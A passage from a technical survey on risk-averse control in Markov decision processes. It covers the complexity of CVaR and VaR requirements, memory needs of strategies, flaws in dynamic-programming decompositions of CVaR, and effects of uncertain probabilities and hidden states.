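Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that such averaging never makes the requirements harder to meet when they concern only expectations and CVaRs. It is therefore enough to consider strategies under which almost all runs that end in the same component earn the same payoffs. Averaging cannot lower the CVaR because surpluses offset deficits, as they do for an investor who divides money between two assets.

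Exact averaging can require infinite memory. To earn 1/2 in both dimensions, a run must keep switching sides while the share of steps it spends moving tends to zero. A controller can achieve this by staying k steps on the k-th visit, but it then has to count without bound. A finite-memory controller that keeps using both sides also keeps moving at some positive rate, so it loses a fixed share of the reward. Requiring a CVaR of at least 1/2 in both dimensions at p = 0.6 rules out that loss. The two payoffs of a run add up to at most 1, so both expectations must be exactly 1/2. At p below 1, a CVaR can equal the expectation only if almost every run earns the same, so almost every run must earn 1/2 in both dimensions.

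Křetínský and Meggendorfer instead say that infinite memory is needed because expectations alone already require it. This seems to be a mistake, because in the example one coin toss that sends half of the runs to each side achieves both expectations with finite memory. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the earlier result behind the claim concerns thresholds that almost every run must meet. They also show that finite memory is enough for expectations combined with VaR requirements if the controller may miss each target by an arbitrarily small amount.

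### Why the bound rises to PSPACE

Since the controller chooses how to divide its time, a component's payoff can be any number in a range, and so can the VaR. There is no longer a finite list of guesses. For one dimension, let P_i be the probability of ending in component i and w_i its contribution to the expectation, which is P_i times the component's payoff. If t is the VaR and c the required CVaR, the requirement is

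Σ w_i + (p − Σ P_i) · t ≥ p · c,

where both sums run over the components that pay less than t. Both P_i and t are unknown, so the constraint contains products of unknowns and is not linear.

The program must also test whether w_i ≤ P_i · t to determine which components belong in the sums. The printed version omits the factor P_i. A component with reward 10 and probability 0.1 contributes only 1 to the expectation, so without the factor its reward would wrongly count as less than t = 5. Restoring the factor adds another product of unknowns but does not change the complexity result.

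Deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution is a problem in the existential theory of the reals. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) places such problems between NP and PSPACE, so the mean-payoff problem with expectation and CVaR requirements is in PSPACE. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that they can be solved in polynomial time if the number of variables is fixed. That does not directly help here, because the program has variables for every state and action, even if there are only two payoffs.

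### What VaR requirements add

Averaging can violate a VaR requirement. In the component with the two sides, suppose the VaR at 0.6 must be 1 in both dimensions, so that each payoff may fall below 1 in at most 60% of runs. Sending half of the runs to each side satisfies this. If every run instead spends half its time on each side, no payoff exceeds 1/2 in either dimension, so both VaRs fall from 1 to 1/2. Both CVaRs nevertheless rise.

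The controller therefore has to treat runs in the same component differently, depending on which thresholds each run is meant to reach. Chatterjee and colleagues sort the runs by the set of thresholds they reach, and use a linear program with separate variables for each of the 2^n possible sets, where n is the number of payoffs. Adding CVaR requirements introduces products of unknowns into this exponentially large program, which gives the EXPSPACE bound for all three types of requirement together.

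VaR requirements alone need no such products, and the linear program solves them in exponential time. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) also gives algorithms for such requirements, for mean payoff and several other payoffs. In 2018 Křetínský and Meggendorfer wrote that nobody knew whether the VaR-only problem was NP-hard.

A small change to a proof by Chatterjee and colleagues appears to settle this. In their MDP, the controller goes round a ring forever and picks "true" or "false" for each variable in every round. For every literal, they require that at least half of the runs pick it in almost every round. No run can do this for both x and "not x", so almost every run must stick to one assignment, and for each variable, half of the runs choose "true" and half choose "false". They also require that at least half of the runs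 satisfy all clauses at once, which is a joint requirement rather than a VaR requirement on a single payoff.

It is unnecessary if the reduction starts from not-all-equal SAT, an NP-complete variant in which every clause must contain both a true and a false literal. If an assignment solves this problem, so does its opposite, and the controller can use one in half of the runs and the other in the rest. Each clause then needs two tests, one for a true literal and one for a false literal. If there are N clauses and each test may fail in at most a fraction 1/(4N) of the runs, at least half of the runs pass all 2N tests, and the assignment used in any of these runs is a solution. By this argument, which is in neither paper, VaR requirements alone are NP-hard for mean payoff.

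### Summary of the results and an open conjecture

The table follows the summary in Křetínský and Meggendorfer's paper and adds the NP-hardness of the VaR-only case. The last column shows what suffices for every problem of that kind.

| Payoffs | Requirements | Complexity | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, either type | One bound | Polynomial time | No memory, no randomness |
| One, either type | Two or more bounds | Polynomial time | Two memory states, random updates |
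| Several, weighted reachability | CVaR, alone or with others | NP-complete; polynomial for a fixed number of payoffs | Two memory states, random updates |
| Several, mean payoff | Expectation and a minimum for almost every run | Polynomial time | Infinite memory, random actions |
| Several, mean payoff | VaR only | NP-hard, in exponential time | Infinite memory, random actions |
| Several, mean payoff | CVaR, with or without expectation | NP-hard, in PSPACE | Infinite memory, random actions |
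| Several, mean payoff | Expectation, VaR and CVaR | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | Infinite memory, random actions |

Křetínský and Meggendorfer conjecture that the upper bounds in the last two rows are too high. They expect that whenever a strategy can meet the CVaR requirements, the VaRs can be written with polynomially many digits. An algorithm could then guess them and check the guess with a linear program, as for reachability. Deciding whether CVaR requirements on mean payoffs can be met would be NP-complete, and deciding all three types together would take exponential time, with the exponent depending only on the number of payoffs.

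If a linear program has a solution, it has one with polynomially many digits. This can fail when unknowns are multiplied together. For example, t · t = 2 has only irrational solutions. A proof of the conjecture would have to show that the products in the CVaR constraints never force such values, and the conjecture still appears to be open.

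## What the results mean for controllers that must avoid rare bad outcomes

A controller can meet every requirement on expectation, VaR and CVaR and still cause harm that the payoff does not reflect. Suppose a server earns 1 per step but loses a million at step 10, when it deletes a customer's data. Its mean payoff is still 1, because the loss's effect on the average shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. The same holds for any finite number of such losses, and for infinitely many if they become rare fast enough, for example at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. If every run follows this pattern, the CVaR is 1 at every p. Weighted reachability has a similar gap, since an accident on the way to a target affects the payoff only if the accident state is itself a target.

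### Making failures count

The designer can close this gap by making failure permanent in the model. A run that enters an absorbing failure state stays there and collects a low reward at every later step, so its mean payoff is low. This suits irreversible failures, such as a rover falling off a cliff, better than recoverable ones, such as a server crash that operators can fix with a restart.

Mean payoff also doesn't show how long the system runs before failing. If every step carries some risk of failure, almost every run eventually fails. A controller that fails once in a thousand steps then has the same mean payoff, and the same CVaR, as one that fails once in a billion. To distinguish them, the designer can set a deadline, add a step counter to the states and make "finished without failure" a target. Over 10,000 steps, the first controller fails almost every time and the second fails about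 once in 100,000 runs.

For harm that the system can recover from, Gaba and Guha (2025), in *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes*, study averages over short stretches of a run. One of their examples is a power plant that must supply 10 MW on average. Producing 240 MW for one hour a day and nothing otherwise meets that average but is useless to a hospital. A window requirement has a maximum length ℓ and a threshold λ. After some finite initial part of the run, every step must begin a window of at most ℓ steps whose average is at least λ. With windows of up to 100 steps, the server that loses a million at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on has a value of about −10,000 instead of its mean payoff of 1, because no window that starts at a loss has a higher average.

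Gaba and Guha prove that, for a given window length, maximising the expected window value while guaranteeing a minimum can be done in polynomial time. The minimum can be required in the worst case, with probability 1, or with some smaller probability. But because the definition exempts a finite initial part of the run, a single disaster doesn't affect whether a window requirement is met, just as it doesn't affect mean payoff.

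### How much a rare disaster weighs

Even if a disaster lowers the payoff, CVaR may give it little weight. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) uses a standard description of CVaR as the lowest expectation an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of runs, multiplying each by at most 1/p. At p = 0.05, a one-in-a-million loss therefore counts at most 20 times as much as in the expectation.

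Suppose action c pays 10, except that with probability one in a million it loses 10,000. Its expectation is 9.99 and its CVaR at p = 0.05 is about 9.80, well above the 5 of the safe action a. Action a has the higher CVaR only if the loss exceeds about 250,000, and the higher expectation only if it exceeds about five million. So the designer still has to assign a numerical loss to the disaster, and that number can determine which action is chosen.

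A smaller p makes the controller more cautious. At p = 0.000001, the CVaR of c is −10,000 and a is clearly better. But at that p, an action that loses 10,000 in half of all runs also has a CVaR of −10,000, so CVaR no longer distinguishes a tiny risk from a large one. The designer can impose requirements at two different values of p by entering the same payoff as two dimensions. For weighted reachability, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time because the number of dimensions is fixed.

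A direct limit on the probability of failure does not account for how bad the failure is. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, regard such limits and CVaR as complementary. The limit adds one linear constraint to the linear program for weighted reachability. In the two-action example, a limit of 1% on runs that end with nothing requires the controller to choose action *a* with probability at least 0.9. The required expectation of 6 allows a probability of at most 0.75, so no strategy meets both requirements.

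Another advantage of a limit of zero is that it does not require accurate transition probabilities, since whether a controller can avoid a state with certainty depends only on which transitions are possible. The drawback is that it can make the controller too cautious to be useful, like the car Majumdar and Pavone describe that never leaves the garage.

### Coin tosses and the single run

Combined requirements can force the controller to choose between actions at random, as in the two-action example. If it takes a with probability 0.75, about 250 of every 1,000 runs take b, and about 25 of these end with nothing. The CVaR of 2.5 applies to all the runs together, before the random choice is made. Once the controller has chosen b, the CVaR is 0, the same as if it always took b.

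Randomisation may be acceptable for data packets, but it is harder to defend if each run is a different patient, because some patients then receive the risky treatment so that the overall average meets the requirement. In the example, a designer who rejects randomisation has to relax one of the two requirements.

### Costs that add up until a goal

Many tasks have a cost that builds up until the system reaches a goal, such as travel time or energy. Meggendorfer studies the CVaR of this total cost. One motivation is path planning for a Mars rover, which makes its journey only once. One of his examples shows how the risk measures can disagree. Action a reaches the goal by a detour of 30 steps, while action b goes straight to the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes a detour of 60 steps. Counting only detour steps, with p = 0.15, the costs are as follows.

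| Action | Expected cost | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| b | 6 | 0 | 40 |

Expectation and VaR favour b, and CVaR favours a.

Although the best strategy may need exponential memory, Meggendorfer gives two exact algorithms. Both use the fact that only the expected remaining cost matters beyond the VaR. If the VaR is n, then

CVaR = n + E_n/p,

where E_n is the expected cost still to come after a cost of n, with runs that have already reached the goal counting as 0. For b this gives 0 + 6/0.15 = 40. It is the threshold formula written for costs, so a wrong n can only make the result too high.

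One algorithm guesses n, makes a copy of the model for each cost level up to n, and uses a linear program to minimise E_n. There may be exponentially many values of n to try, but the VaR of the best strategy cannot exceed the CVaR of any other strategy, so the search can stop when n passes the lowest CVaR found so far.

The other algorithm is a form of value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state from its successors. For each state, it stores a convex polygon of achievable pairs rather than a single number. Each pair contains the probability of reaching the goal at a cost of at most n and the expected cost still to come after that. The algorithm computes the polygons for larger n from weighted sums of the successors' polygons, and a single computation can cover several values of p. Both algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

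Meggendorfer tested them at p = 0.1 on an ordinary desktop computer. In the grid models, a robot must reach its charging station and stand still whenever a randomly moving janitor is close. The FireWire and WLAN models describe communication protocols.

| Model | States | Expectation only | CVaR, value iteration | CVaR, linear programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, width 16 | 6,396 | 2 s | 11 s | 2,373 s |
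| Grid, width 32 | 12,796 | 15 s | 221 s | over an hour |
| WLAN | 87,345 | 1 s | 1 s | out of memory |
| FireWire | 138,130 | 3 s | 3 s | out of memory |

Exact CVaR control is feasible for models of this size, and on the two protocols it takes hardly longer than minimising the expectation. But Meggendorfer did not compare how the two kinds of strategy behave, so the measurements don't show how much risk CVaR control removes. On the largest grid, for example, the lowest possible CVaR is 40.8 steps, but the paper does not give the CVaR of the strategy with the lowest expectation.

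These algorithms need costs that never go down. If a run can also recover some of its cost, as when a battery recharges, it can leave the tail again after entering it. Piribauer and Baier (2020), in *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes*, prove that with weights of either sign, deciding whether the best CVaR exceeds a given number is at least as hard as the Positivity problem. That problem concerns sequences in which each term is a fixed linear combination of the k terms before it:

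u_(n+k) = α₁ · u_(n+k−1) + … + α_k · u_n.

The question is whether every term is at least 0, given rational coefficients and starting values. For example, if each term is the previous one minus the one before that, the starting values 1 and 1 lead to 0 and then −1, so the answer is no. Computing terms one by one will eventually find a negative term if there is one, but it can never confirm that there is none.

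Mathematicians have solved special cases, including sequences with small k. When the journal version of *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* appeared in April 2024, nobody knew whether any algorithm could solve the general problem. Even an algorithm for k = 6 would be a breakthrough in number theory. The hardness result applies to the exact threshold question, so good approximations may still be possible.

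### Why step-by-step dynamic programming fails

Most methods for planning and learning in MDPs depend on dynamic programming, which computes the value of a state from the values of its successors. This works for the expectation because a state's expectation is the weighted average of its successors' expectations. A state's CVaR cannot be computed this way from its successors' CVaRs at the same p, because most of the worst cases may come from one successor.

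In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed solving this by treating the current tail fraction as part of the state. An imaginary adversary divides the tail among the successor states, and the controller picks the best action for each state and tail fraction. Many later papers adopted the method, and others applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that the method correctly evaluates a fixed strategy whose actions do not depend on the tail fraction. But the method can fail to find the best strategy, no matter how finely the range of tail fractions is divided.

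An extension of the two-action example shows the error. Suppose p is 0.5, and half of the runs, chosen by chance, end immediately with a payoff of 8, while the other half reach the choice between a and b. If the controller takes a, every run in the worst half pays 5, so the CVaR is 5. If it takes b, the worst half consists of 5% of all runs, which pay 0, and 45%, which pay 8, so the CVaR is 7.2. Randomising cannot improve on this. The table gives the method's values for three ways of dividing the tail. In this example, the share of the tail assigned to the choice equals the tail fraction at that choice.

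| Share of the tail at the choice | Value with a | Value with b | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

The CVaR of each action is the lowest value in its column, 5 for a and 7.2 for b. The method instead finds the lowest value in the last column, 7.4, which no strategy achieves. It lets the controller change its action in response to how the adversary divides the tail, but a real controller has to commit to a strategy beforehand. At a share of 0.2 the two actions tie, so the method may return action a, whose true CVaR is only 5.

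Godbout and Durand trace such errors to an inconsistency. For example, the method assigns a tail fraction of 0.2 to the strategy that plays a at fractions up to 0.2 and b above, so the strategy plays a. The true worst half of cases then lies entirely at the choice, so the fraction there should be 1, but at 1 the strategy would play b. They prove that the computed value is exact if and only if a consistent assignment of tail fractions exists, and too high otherwise. Errors in this direction are bad for safety because they make a strategy look better than it is.

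Godbout and Durand prove that no single deterministic strategy based on the state and the current tail fraction can be best for every initial tail fraction p. In an MDP from Hau and colleagues, the best strategies for p = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a tail fraction of 0.5, but each requires a different action there. They therefore advise training a separate strategy for each level of risk.

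Hau and colleagues confirm that dynamic programming still works if it tracks the reward accumulated so far, although this can make the state space very large. A designer can also replace CVaR with a penalty for outcomes below a fixed threshold. *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (Baier, Piribauer and Starke, 2024) shows that a controller can optimise this objective with finite memory and no randomisation. The threshold penalty also avoids a flaw of variance penalties, under which the best strategy minimises further rewards after a very good start.

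Applying CVaR at every step, as Majumdar and Pavone prefer, restores dynamic programming but no longer computes the CVaR of the total payoff. Suppose that half of the runs yield 10 and the others reach a state where they yield 0 with probability 0.2 and 10 otherwise. The total payoff has the same distribution as b, so its CVaR at p = 0.2 is 5. Applied stepwise, CVaR is 0 at the second state, and since half of the runs go there, it is also 0 at the start. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), under fairly general assumptions, the expectation and the worst case are the only coherent risk measures that can be applied stepwise and still depend only on the distribution of the return.

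### Choosing among strategies with the best CVaR

Several strategies may share the lowest possible CVaR but differ in expected cost. Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2022), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, use expected cost to choose among them. Once the controller can guarantee that a run's total cost will not exceed the VaR, it may choose riskier actions as long as that guarantee holds. This cannot worsen the CVaR, and it often lowers the expected cost.

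In one test, a gambler starts with 5 units of money and can bet in ten rounds with favourable odds. At p = 0.2, a strategy that minimises only the CVaR yields 17 units on average, and the new strategy yields 24. Both average about 8 units in the worst fifth of games. The strategy with the best expectation yields 42 units on average, but under 3 in the worst fifth.

Rigter and colleagues also simulated car journeys across Los Angeles using data from real traffic sensors. The strategy with the lowest expected time averaged 120 minutes overall and 316 minutes in the worst 2% of journeys. Their strategy for p = 0.02 averaged 164 minutes overall and 211 minutes in the worst 2%. It therefore lengthens the average journey by 44 minutes to cut 105 minutes from the worst-case average. Few commuters would accept that trade-off, but an ambulance service carrying donor organs might.

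These averages come from 20,000 simulated runs per strategy and are informative in themselves. The strategies may not have the best possible CVaR, however, because the algorithm builds on the method that Hau and colleagues later refuted. For weighted reachability, a designer can make the same choice exactly with the linear programs of Křetínský and Meggendorfer, first finding the highest CVaR and then maximising the expectation with that CVaR as a constraint.

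### Unknown probabilities and hidden states

All of Křetínský and Meggendorfer's results assume that the designer knows every transition probability and that the controller always sees the current state. Small errors in the probabilities can matter. If action b actually ends with nothing with probability 0.12 instead of 0.1, the controller must take a with probability at most 0.737 to achieve the required expectation of 6, but at least 0.75 to achieve the required CVaR of 2 at p = 0.05. No strategy can then meet both requirements, including the one computed using 0.1.

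The designer can specify a range for each probability and demand a guarantee that holds for every value in it. Latha and colleagues prove that, for total reward and mean payoff, deciding whether a CVaR threshold can be met is then at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games, in which two players compete over whether a randomly moving token reaches a target. Nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm for these games. No upper bound is known for the complexity of the CVaR problem in such uncertain models.

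Hidden states are worse. In October 2026, Latha and colleagues proved that if the controller sees only partial information about the state, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it can reach a given CVaR for mean payoff or for total reward without a time limit. Their proof uses a target that pays v at every step. If the controller reaches it with probability q, the CVaR of the mean payoff is

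v · max(0, 1 − (1 − q)/p).

This value never falls as q rises, so an algorithm for CVaR could determine whether the controller can reach the target with high enough probability. It could also determine whether any given program ever stops (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. The difficulty comes more from the hidden states than from CVaR, since strict thresholds on the expectation are also undecidable. With a fixed time limit, an algorithm can answer the CVaR question, and for discounted rewards, one can approximate the best CVaR to any precision.

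### Robots and learned controllers

Robots rarely see the full state, so recent planning methods work with finite horizons and approximations. Pariente and Indelman evaluate the CVaR of a strategy's total cost while the robot is operating. They simulate a simplified model and use it to derive upper and lower bounds on the CVaR in the original model. The planner can then discard actions that the bounds show to be worse than others. The bounds hold with a probability that the user chooses, and in simulated tests they reliably separated safe from dangerous strategies with much less computation. They do not account for errors in the original model.

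Guarantees from samples also need many more runs when p is small. Pariente and Indelman quote a bound for independent samples of a continuous cost within a known range. For p = 0.05, the bound gives about 41,000 runs as enough to be 95% sure that the estimate does not understate the CVaR by more than a tenth of the range. For p = 0.000001, it gives about two billion.

Two other methods apply CVaR to the costs of single steps. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) does this for planning with hidden states and offers performance guarantees. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does it for learned controllers, using the long-run distribution of step costs. Suppose that every run costs 100 in 1% of its steps and nothing in the others. Every run then has a mean cost of 1, so the CVaR over runs is 1 at every p, but the CVaR over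 steps at p = 0.05 is 20. The long-run CVaR over steps therefore reflects recurring high costs that the mean payoff averages out, but a single disaster has no effect on it. The second paper proves, under assumptions that include a unique best action in every state, that a solution of its optimality equation gives the long-run CVaR of the corresponding strategy. This result applies to the equation's exact solution, which a controller still in training has not reached.
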